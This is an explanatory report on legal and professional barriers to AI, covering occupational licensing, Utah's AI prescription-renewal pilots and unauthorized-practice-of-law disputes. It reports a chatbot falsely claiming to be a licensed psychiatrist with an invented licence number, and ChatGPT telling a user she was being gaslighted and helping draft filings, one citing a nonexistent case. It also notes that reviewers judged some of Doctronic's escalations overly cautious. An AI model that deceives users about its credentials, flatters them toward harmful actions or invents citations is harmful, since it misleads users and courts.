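# Legal, regulatory and professional barriers to AI acting in the world

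## How law and custom decide what AI may do

An AI system may be able to do a job but not be allowed to. Statutes, court rules, contracts and purchasing procedures reserve many acts for people, or let a machine perform them only after an official has approved it or a person has signed for the result. These are formal barriers, meaning legal, contractual or official requirements that someone must meet before an AI system may lawfully do a particular thing.

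A chatbot can draft a motion (a written request for a ruling) in minutes, but it cannot file one. As Richmond (2025) explains in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every paper that a represented party files in a federal civil case. Litigants without a lawyer must sign personally. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, by Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, explains that filers vouch that they have made a reasonable inquiry and have evidence for their factual claims. It usually doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Use of Generative AI*, for example, allows filers to use ChatGPT as long as they verify its output. But one judge's order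 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, bans the use of AI, other than search engines, to prepare any filing, and a violation can lead to dismissal of the lawsuit.

### Five things the law reserves to people

An analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has sorted such rules by what they keep in human hands. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, distinguishes:

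- Who may act. An occupational licence is government permission without which a person may not do a legally defined kind of work. Rinehart calls this the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for the permission at all.
- Who must be involved. US freight trains must carry two crew members, while European countries have gone down to one.
- Who decides. Software may summarize all the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
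- Who controls the machine. Automated systems do much of the flying on a commercial aircraft, and the law still requires a pilot and a copilot.
- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers certify regulatory filings, and a broker-dealer must supervise its trading algorithms.

The categories overlap (Rule 11 is partly about who may act and partly about who is responsible for the result), and they differ widely in how much they let a machine do. On a train or in a cockpit, automation can take over nearly all the work while the person remains employed, whereas a licensing law can bar a machine from doing the work at all. Legislators are still adding requirements. Rinehart counts seven states that in the past year passed laws requiring human involvement in insurance coverage or reimbursement decisions.

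Many obstacles to using AI exist even where no law prohibits it. A hospital may decline a lawful system because nobody will agree to pay for its mistakes. A US government agency generally cannot run a computer system until an official has formally accepted the security risk, a step called authorization to operate. A union contract can limit what an employer may automate, and residents who dislike a technology can press their city council for a moratorium, or temporary halt. Some of these obstacles are as binding as a statute, but an insurer, a purchasing officer, a union or a neighborhood can lift them, often without a legislature.

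### How an occupational licence works

Licensing begins with a statute that defines a set of acts and forbids anyone without a licence to perform them. People often confuse it with two less strict arrangements. Under a certification scheme, anyone may do the work, but only those who have passed the test may call themselves certified. A title rule restricts who may use a word such as "accountant" but lets anyone offer the service. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017), a survey of American licensing boards, excludes both from its definition of licensing. The distinction matters a great deal to an AI company because a chatbot can comply with a title rule by not using the title.

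Statutory definitions tend to be broad, and most predate the technology. Rinehart cites a federal court in North Carolina that upheld the state's restriction on drone operators, whose maps and models the state treated as unlicensed "surveying." Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act prohibits any person from practicing medicine, or attempting to offer to, without a licence. It also lets the state medical board ask a court for an injunction without showing that anyone was injured.

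In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board went to court over a chatbot under the state's medical practice act. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) names Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, a service where users converse with customizable characters. One character, "Emilie," was described as a "Doctor of psychiatry." It told a state investigator that it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invented licence number. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen say they believe this is the first time a state medical board has used such an act against an AI chatbot in court.

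They doubt that the method will reach many cases. The Pennsylvania statute covers both claiming to be a doctor and doing what doctors do, and the suit relies on the first. Companies can stop their products from making such claims, and many already attach disclaimers. The statute is of little help against the conduct, because in mental health care conversation is the treatment. With a human therapist, an appointment, a fee or a consulting room marks when talk becomes therapy, but a chatbot on a flat subscription that also helps with homework has no such markers.

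A licensing board usually has to draw these lines. Legislatures give boards the power to interpret the statute, write rules with the force of law, admit applicants and discipline licence-holders. A board can also send cease-and-desist letters to people without a licence or take them to court, and in many professions unlicensed practice is a crime. AI complicates this enforcement. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, observes that when ChatGPT writes a contract, it is unclear whether the offender is the person who typed the request or OpenAI, which built the system. The same uncertainty applies to state rules against the unauthorized practice of law.

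### Who sits on the boards

Allensworth identified 1,790 state licensing boards and read the statutes that created them. By law, 1,515 of the boards (85 percent) must have a majority of active licence holders from the profession they regulate. The professions' actual control is greater, because seats for members of the public are often vacant and some boards do not let those members vote.

The Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) concerned one such board. Practicing dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of its eight seats. Around 2003, people who were not dentists began to sell teeth whitening in the state at lower prices. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about harm to customers. Although state law did not specify that whitening was dentistry, the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist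 letters, many of them warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls suggesting that they evict whitening kiosks. The sellers left the market. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, then charged the board with suppressing competition.

The board claimed state-action immunity, a doctrine dating from 1943 that exempts a state acting as a sovereign from federal antitrust law. The Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the board. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market.

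The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers* compared dental board statutes from before the ruling with those in force ten years later. It found that no state had reduced practitioners' control and that Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota had added practitioner seats. The foundation, which litigates against licensing rules, overstates the holding when it describes almost all dental boards as violating the Court's standard. A board made up of dentists remains lawful but loses its immunity when nobody supervises it. A count of seats would also miss any state that responded by reviewing its board's decisions.

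Under the ruling, an unsupervised board takes an antitrust risk if it sends threatening letters to an AI software company based on its own reading of an old statute. A legislature can ban the same software without that risk, because the Court treats state legislation as automatically exempt from antitrust law. Legislatures can also overrule boards. When the Texas dental board declared in 2020 that dentists could not treat patients remotely, the foundation sued, and the legislature then took away the board's power to ban the practice.

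### How much work needs a licence

In the United States, 21.6 percent of employed people hold a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. That includes some people whose present job may not require one. Allensworth estimates that almost 20 percent of workers must have a licence. Other estimates are 25 percent or more, partly because they define a licence differently. Allensworth counts only permissions that require a significant investment in education or examination.

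The average conceals a great deal. Any estimate of how long licensing could delay AI's effects depends on where the licences are:

| Occupational group | Share holding a licence, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 71.3% |
| Legal | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 48.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19.1% |
| Business and financial operations | 17.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.9% |
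| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% |

Licensing therefore hardly restricts AI in programming and clerical work, but it does in medicine, law and teaching. Even in the licensed fields, the figures describe people rather than tasks, and some of what a nurse does in a day does not require a nursing licence.

### Protection of the public, or of the profession

Defenders of licensing argue that a patient cannot easily tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, and that a mistake may be irreversible, so the state should check competence beforehand and keep the power to punish afterwards. Vanderbilt Law School describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain," in which a profession regulates itself in return for protecting the public. The argument extends fairly easily to software. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, published by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, summarizes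 an opinion piece that makes this case. Once a system evaluates one person's circumstances and recommends an action, the piece argues, its output is hard to call general information, and a licensed adviser who did the same would owe duties to the client and be subject to discipline. There is also evidence of danger from a test, cited by Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen, in which language models and therapy chatbots mishandled psychiatric emergencies and encouraged delusions.

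Critics reply that licensing mostly protects people who already have licences. According to a review by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Allensworth's book *The Licensing Racket* relies on estimates that licensing cuts the number of providers in a profession by 17 to 27 percent and raises prices by about 10 percent, with no clear effect on quality. Requirements also rise over time. Tennessee's board for alcohol and drug counselors first required 1,500 hours of supervised practice and raised this to 6,000 over 30 years. Discipline is weak too. In cases where Tennessee's medical board had evidence of sexual misconduct, two-thirds of the doctors kept their licences. The R Street Institute, another free-market group, adds that licensing makes it harder for workers displaced by AI to enter new occupations, because they need new permissions.

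The evidence on prices and supply is strong enough to show that licensing boards do more than protect patients. It does not show that the work would be safe without a licence, and nearly all of it concerns people shut out of an occupation, not machines. Allensworth would still keep licensing for work that takes "professional judgment," the application of complex knowledge to an individual case. She includes law and medicine in this category.

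AI also challenges that idea most in those fields. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that a licence certifies scarce human judgment, and that licensing law has no way to express what the licence means when the judgment came from a machine. Its proposals include a licence for the whole AI-assisted workflow and strict liability for whoever signs the output. Either would still protect the customer without assuming that a person did the thinking.

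### State, federal and European rules

US states license occupations, so a doctor who treats patients remotely generally needs a licence in the patient's state. The federal government regulates products such as aircraft, medicines and medical devices. A medical chatbot can fall under both, because it may count as an unlicensed practitioner under state law and as a medical device under federal law. Where the two levels conflict, federal law prevails. Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides state or local rules, can remove fifty different requirements at once, with or without replacing them. Scholars who have proposed a federal statute for clinical AI told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that they accept preemption only when it comes with a real federal standard.

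Two milder measures leave the general rule in place. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator suspends specific rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision, as Utah has done for AI that renews prescriptions. A safe harbor is a promise in law or policy not to punish conduct that meets stated conditions. Rule 11 contains one. According to the legal website Florida Justice, a party who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the opponent 21 days before filing it, and the opponent can use that time to withdraw or correct the challenged paper.

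The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans a few uses, requires measures such as documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act does not regulate professional credentials, so a system that complies with it may still be barred by a member state's rules on who can practice medicine or law.

### Stopping an act and raising its cost

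Laws on AI therapy include both outright bans and rules that allow it under certain conditions. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Utah permits such chatbots if they make the required disclosures, according to *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Counts of bans can be misleading, because MultiState described the law Tennessee passed in spring 2026 as prohibiting chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, which is much narrower than a ban on therapy.

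Requiring a human signature on AI work raises its cost by an amount that depends on how long an honest review takes. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief, and a chatbot can draft it for almost nothing. The saving is about 90 percent if checking the draft takes one hour, but only 20 percent if it takes eight, however good the draft is. Better models don't increase the saving unless they also make checking faster or the law accepts a lighter check. The number of available reviewers also limits how much work can be done.

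Estimates of AI's economic reach often fail to separate legal barriers from practical ones. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a prompt that requests two scores for each occupational task. The first is the share AI could complete if no barriers existed, and the second is the share it could feasibly complete for a typical employer. The second score combines licensing and liability rules with implementation costs and the state of the employer's computer systems. A low score could therefore mean that the law forbids the work or that the software still costs more than it saves, and falling prices reduce only the latter problem.

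A licensing requirement can also be slow enough to meet that it works as a ban. Allensworth told Marketplace about a programmer in Tennessee who sold schools and hospitals a system that recognized the faces of people barred from the premises. The state's board for alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence. The programmer was free to apply for one, but it would have taken months, and by then competitors had caught up.

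## Medical licences and AI that prescribes

Unlike the Tennessee programmer, a company whose software prescribes drugs has no licence it can apply for, because only people can hold a medical licence. Utah has been trying a way round this since October 2025. It promises selected companies that it will not enforce certain licensing rules against them while it gathers evidence on whether their software is safe.

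### Two regulators

States license doctors, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, including software meant to diagnose or treat disease. This split works well enough for a surgeon and a scalpel, but badly for a program that questions a patient, concludes that a drug is still suitable and sends an order to the pharmacy, because the program is a product doing what states regard as a doctor's job.

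Some medical software escapes FDA regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts programs that help clinicians make decisions, on four conditions:

- The software does not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- Its recommendations go to a health professional.
- The professional can examine the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

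In January 2026, the FDA made its guidance on the exemption more lenient toward programs that give a doctor one recommendation instead of several options. The FDA cannot remove the four conditions through guidance because they are in the statute.

This exemption plausibly covers an AI that drafts a renewal for a doctor to approve. It is much less likely to cover an AI that sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy, because no professional sees the recommendation first. Utah's pilots begin with doctor approval and are designed to move to sending renewals directly. A system could therefore go from exempt to regulated as a device without any change to its code.

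The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds a second problem, because it allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. Congress let the states decide which practitioners could prescribe, but it assumed that they would hold a licence.

In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state sandbox can suspend state requirements but not federal ones. That leaves open whether a prescribing AI is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's permission before launch, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe.

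The federal barrier has not stopped anyone in Utah. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. This is weaker protection than Utah's waiver, because the FDA can change its mind, while Utah signed a contract setting out what it would not enforce.

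### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 through SB 149. The office runs Utah's sandbox through "regulatory mitigation" agreements, each covering one company and one product. The agency that enforces the relevant rule must also sign each agreement, and for medicine that is the Division of Professional Licensing.

The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a startup that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The parties signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025. The published copy, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), still has "draft" in its heading. For 12 months, Doctronic's AI may authorize pharmacists to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The division promises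 not to treat this as unlicensed practice and relaxes some telehealth rules. All other law still applies, including federal law and a patient's right to sue. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

One clause protects doctors rather than software. Each renewal is issued in the name of a human doctor, who may never have dealt with the patient, and the division agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. This fits poorly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched." The named doctor provides the licence that federal law seems to require, but the state gives up part of its power to enforce the standards attached to it.

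### How a renewal works

The patient first proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name on it to the patient's and reads the drug and dose. It then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.

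The AI then asks the patient why they take the drug and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back for a doctor to examine.

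The AI may not start a treatment or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs (press accounts usually give 191), including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, the legal category that covers opioids and most other drugs with a high risk of abuse.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
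2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after the fact.
3. After that, doctors check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10 percent sample, which would be far less checking than the contract sets out.

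The office has since made it harder to leave the first phase. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, moving the whole list to phase two will require doctors to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

### The first five months

Doctronic's early results come from phase one, when doctors still checked everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved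 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Reviewers judged 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious.

Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve 72. The first doctor would accept about 65 or 66 of these, and the second would accept about four of those the first did not, leaving about two that neither would find appropriate on the information collected. The AI would escalate the other 28 requests to a doctor, though about nine of them would not have needed one.

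The 97 percent figure deserves less weight than the 91. Only cases in which the first doctor hesitated went to a second, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor, to see how often the first had been too lenient. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that state officials prepared for the medical board, includes a more useful comparison, which found that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging if the doctors' judgments are good, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent evaluation.

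The sample is also too small to reveal rare harms. Even if none of the 250 patients in the original first phase had a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of patients). That would be alarming for a service meant to handle routine refills on a large scale. In phase one, a doctor also checks the AI's prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy, so an absence of incidents would reflect the safety of the AI and the doctor together.

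The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months of operation, and rated the disagreements between the AI and doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had planned to measure this mostly in later phases.

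The argument that the pilot helps patients therefore still rests on estimates from outside it. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 percent of the problem comes from the difficulty of getting a prescription. Nobody has yet shown that the pilot's patients take their medicine more reliably. Doctronic also advertises that its treatment plans match doctors' 99 percent of the time, as Deseret News (2026) reported. In its proposal to the state, the company bases this figure on a study of 500 urgent-care visits that its founders co-wrote. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medication, where the first reviewers agreed less often.

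Adam Oskowitz, another co-founder, has said the company can tune the system to approve more of the requests it now escalates. This would save doctors' time, but it would usually also let through more bad renewals. In its slides, the state calls the system's overcaution "good."

### The medical board's objection

Doctors' organizations objected as soon as the state announced the program in January 2026. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

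Utah's own medical board acted later, on April 20, when 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the program immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a refill is a medical decision because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

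The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that a doctor was reviewing every refill, and that the program therefore already met the standard of care. It also reminded the members that their board is advisory, and complained in a footnote that they should have deliberated in a public meeting.

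A profession's objection to AI carries much less force where its board is advisory. Utah's doctors could only write a letter, because the power to enforce the licensing laws belongs to the state's licensing division, which had signed the agreement. North Carolina's dentists had been able to use their board's authority to threaten teeth whiteners out of business.

The department's reply was a fair answer for phase one, but it did little to address the board's objection to phases two and three, in which a renewal reaches the pharmacy before any doctor has reviewed it.

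The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up that problem two weeks later, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6. Critics had pointed out that Doctronic can see which prescriptions a patient has filled but not the patient's full medical record, which might show failing kidneys or a new pregnancy. The office replied that much ordinary prescribing is no better informed. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never treated, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber.

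The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. A patient's history also matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles. The office still decided not to require access to records. By one estimate, 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude the people the pilot is most likely to help. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and write down the reason if they decline.

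The office argued partly that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes that patients on blood thinners such as apixaban should have current laboratory results on file and see a doctor at about day 90, with similar conditions for the diuretic chlorthalidone. Both drugs are on the list. If these conditions are medically necessary, the list was less cautious than the office assumed, and the board's concern had some merit.

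The board did win some changes. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative used in a headache remedy. The office also told Doctronic to delete a line in its terms of service that said the company could not be liable for malpractice. Officials and the board set up a joint working group, which now comments on proposals before the state approves them.

### From refills to first prescriptions

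In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello considered most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but warned of "scope creep", because approval of one medical use of AI tends to lead quickly to a much larger role than anyone had planned. Utah had by then approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medications. Legion's AI must hand over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, a severe side effect or pregnancy.

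In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise and care plans for women. Nolla Health goes further than the other two, with an AI that diagnoses a condition and writes the first prescription for it.

Nolla treats only adults with mild or moderate acne, and only with creams and other topical drugs. The AI uses photographs of the face and a structured questionnaire to choose among treatments that doctors have approved in advance. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the starting price as $4.99 a month.

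| Pilot | What the AI may do | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | First 250 patients (now 250 prescriptions per drug group) | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion | Renew some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests; agreement must exceed 98% | Next 1,000 requests; agreement must exceed 99% | Random monthly sample |
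| Nolla | Diagnose acne and prescribe topical drugs | First 100 patients | Daily, for the next 500 patients | Weekly sample |

Under its agreement, Doctronic must measure how often it agrees with doctors, among other things, but no minimum is set. Legion must exceed 98 percent to leave the first stage, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's description of the pilot. Doctronic's figures of 91 and 97 percent would both fall short. Legion's shorter list of psychiatric drugs may justify a stricter standard, but a stated minimum also lets everyone see when a company has failed.

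Nolla's contract shows that the state learned from the first one. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm its AI causes and requires it to submit its terms of service before launch.

The case for FDA regulation is stronger for Nolla than for Doctronic because Nolla's system diagnoses acne partly from photographs, and software that analyzes medical images falls outside the exemption for decision support. A human doctor's approval in the first stage would not make the system exempt. Utah's FAQ correctly states that the state's pilots do not affect the FDA's jurisdiction, so Utah cannot protect Nolla if the FDA decides to act.

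*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026 and does not renew automatically, so the office has to decide whether to continue it. The original contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the FAQ mentions up to two extensions. Nolla's pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

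### States that closed the door

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025, bans the use of AI to conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support. The law covers the act of therapy, so a disclaimer does not exempt a company. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

Under Legion's agreement, an AI can renew a patient's psychiatric drug in Utah, while Illinois forbids it to offer the same patient talk therapy. This is odd, because most people would consider talk therapy the gentler intervention. The difference is partly due to how easily each task can be checked. A refill has a short list of right answers, and a doctor can review it in minutes. Therapy is a long conversation in which harm may build up slowly, and nobody has an equivalent of the 250-patient test for it. But a ban also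 prevents a state from collecting the evidence that might justify lifting it, whereas Utah at least gets monthly reports.

### Proposals to license the machine

Utah's agreements are temporary, and a one-year agreement is too short to build a national business on. Hooper Lundy, a health-care law firm, lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among the other states with sandboxes, and Doctronic has held talks with regulators in Arizona. A company that expanded this way would have to negotiate with each state separately and would still face the federal uncertainty.

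Several bills would create more lasting arrangements. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed measures to license medical AI or let it prescribe. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would let an AI count as a practitioner under federal drug law, but only if the state authorized it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized it. This would settle Gerke's question about who may prescribe. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations, which Utah cannot grant, for up to ten years.

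In the executive branch, the Department of Health and Human Services asked for advice on how it could use regulation, payment and research funding to speed up the adoption of clinical AI, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

Utah officials have asked the state's medical board to help evaluate four long-term models, along with about 40 new pilot proposals. One model would keep the AI under a collaborating doctor. Another would treat it much like a medical graduate: the FDA would evaluate its training, the state would supervise a "digital residency," and the licensing division would oversee it afterwards. The other two rely on formal clinical trials and on continuous monitoring for errors and bias as the software changes. The residency model comes closest to a real licence, but a company can replace its software overnight, and the state would then have to decide whether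 the new version needs to qualify again.

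## The lawyers' monopoly on legal advice

Chatbots give legal advice to the public every day, without the written permission that Utah's medical pilot programs needed. Much of this advice probably counts as the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), which means providing services reserved for lawyers without being one. Regulators have mostly left chatbots alone, but the ban on UPL still discourages investment in legal software. In March 2026, an insurer used it to sue OpenAI.

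### What counts as practicing law

Utah's rule defines the practice of law as representing another person's interests by applying the law to "that person's facts and circumstances" when advising or assisting them or drafting documents for them. The text appears in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), papers from a committee on reforming the regulation of legal services. Anyone may publish legal forms or general legal information. Unauthorized practice is a misdemeanor, and people harmed by it can sue.

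Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long Utah landlords have to return a deposit. The answer is general information. The tenant then says that the landlord kept $900 for a ten-year-old carpet, and asks for a letter demanding the money back. If the chatbot writes one, it has applied the law to one person's facts and drafted a document. A neighbor who did this would arguably be practicing law. Utah's rule counts companies as persons, so the chatbot's owner could be liable too.

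The company could answer that its chatbot represents nobody, and that the tenant is acting for themselves with the help of a product, which the rule allows. But the committee's working group on AI thinks that using ChatGPT for personal legal advice and court filings would likely be the unauthorized practice of law.

Tax software raises the same problem. It asks about a user's wages and children, applies the tax code and produces a return. Utah lets accountants and tax preparers do this, but the software does it without an accountant. The working group says the software would meet the definition of the unauthorized practice of law in some places, though nobody proposes to ban it.

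The monopoly used to be much narrower. Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice law. Illinois was stricter, but its early concern was unlicensed people representing others in court. Companies later began doing transactional and clerical legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

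### Few prosecutions, cautious investors

Prosecutions for the unauthorized practice of law are uncommon in the United States. The Utah Supreme Court working group suggests that this may be because regulators lack resources or act mainly when consumers are harmed. It also cites scholars who found that lawyers report unauthorized practice more often than consumers do. Similarly, North Carolina's dentists complained about teeth whitening when few customers had.

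Even a small risk of prosecution can deter an investor. If a court barred ChatGPT from answering legal questions, OpenAI would lose one of the product's many uses, but a startup that sells only legal help could lose its whole business. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) explains that the rules on unauthorized practice also differ from state to state in wording and enforcement. Legal aid groups with little money hesitate for the same reason. The rules therefore deter tools designed for legal work more than they deter general chatbots.

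This matters because many people have no lawyer to turn to. According to the center, courts rule against as many as 95 percent of defendants in some debt collection cases because the defendants never respond. A tool that helped them file an answer could be valuable even if it were worse than a lawyer. The center also warns that developers have released many legal AI tools with little evidence that they are accurate or leave users better off.

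A second rule makes it harder to solve the problem by hiring lawyers. Most states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which bars non-lawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its legal fees. A software company with ordinary investors therefore generally can't employ lawyers to check its chatbot's advice and sell the result as a law firm's service. A law firm generally can't sell shares to a venture capital fund to pay for software, either. Arizona abolished its version of the rule in 2021. One speaker told Utah's working group about research that traces the rule to protectionism, on the grounds that automobile clubs had provided legal services before it existed.

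### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre worked for a logistics company whose disability insurance came from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. The insurer ended her benefits in 2021 and she sued. In January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and giving up all further claims. A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and he replied that the case could not be reopened.

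According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in federal court in Chicago, she uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT said she was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason." She then added the insurer to a second lawsuit. Across the two cases she filed dozens of motions and requests, one of which cited a court decision that does not exist.

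The insurer makes three claims against OpenAI:

- Tortious interference with a contract. ChatGPT knew about the settlement and induced Dela Torre to break it.
- Abuse of process. OpenAI helped her use court filings to harass the insurer.
- Unlicensed practice of law. ChatGPT gave her legal advice and drafted her court papers, although neither it nor OpenAI has a licence.

Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants an order permanently barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. The order could affect far more people than the damages would, because in its complaint Nippon Life counts legal research, analysis and drafting as practicing law. To obey, OpenAI would probably have to make ChatGPT refuse many legal questions from people in the state.

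In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is "not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The company said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

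The personhood argument does not settle much, because the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. The insurer has replied that a company is responsible for its tool. ChatGPT's conduct also looks like legal practice. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) concludes that it would likely have been the unauthorized practice of law if a person had done it, because ChatGPT assessed Dela Torre's own circumstances and helped draft her filings.

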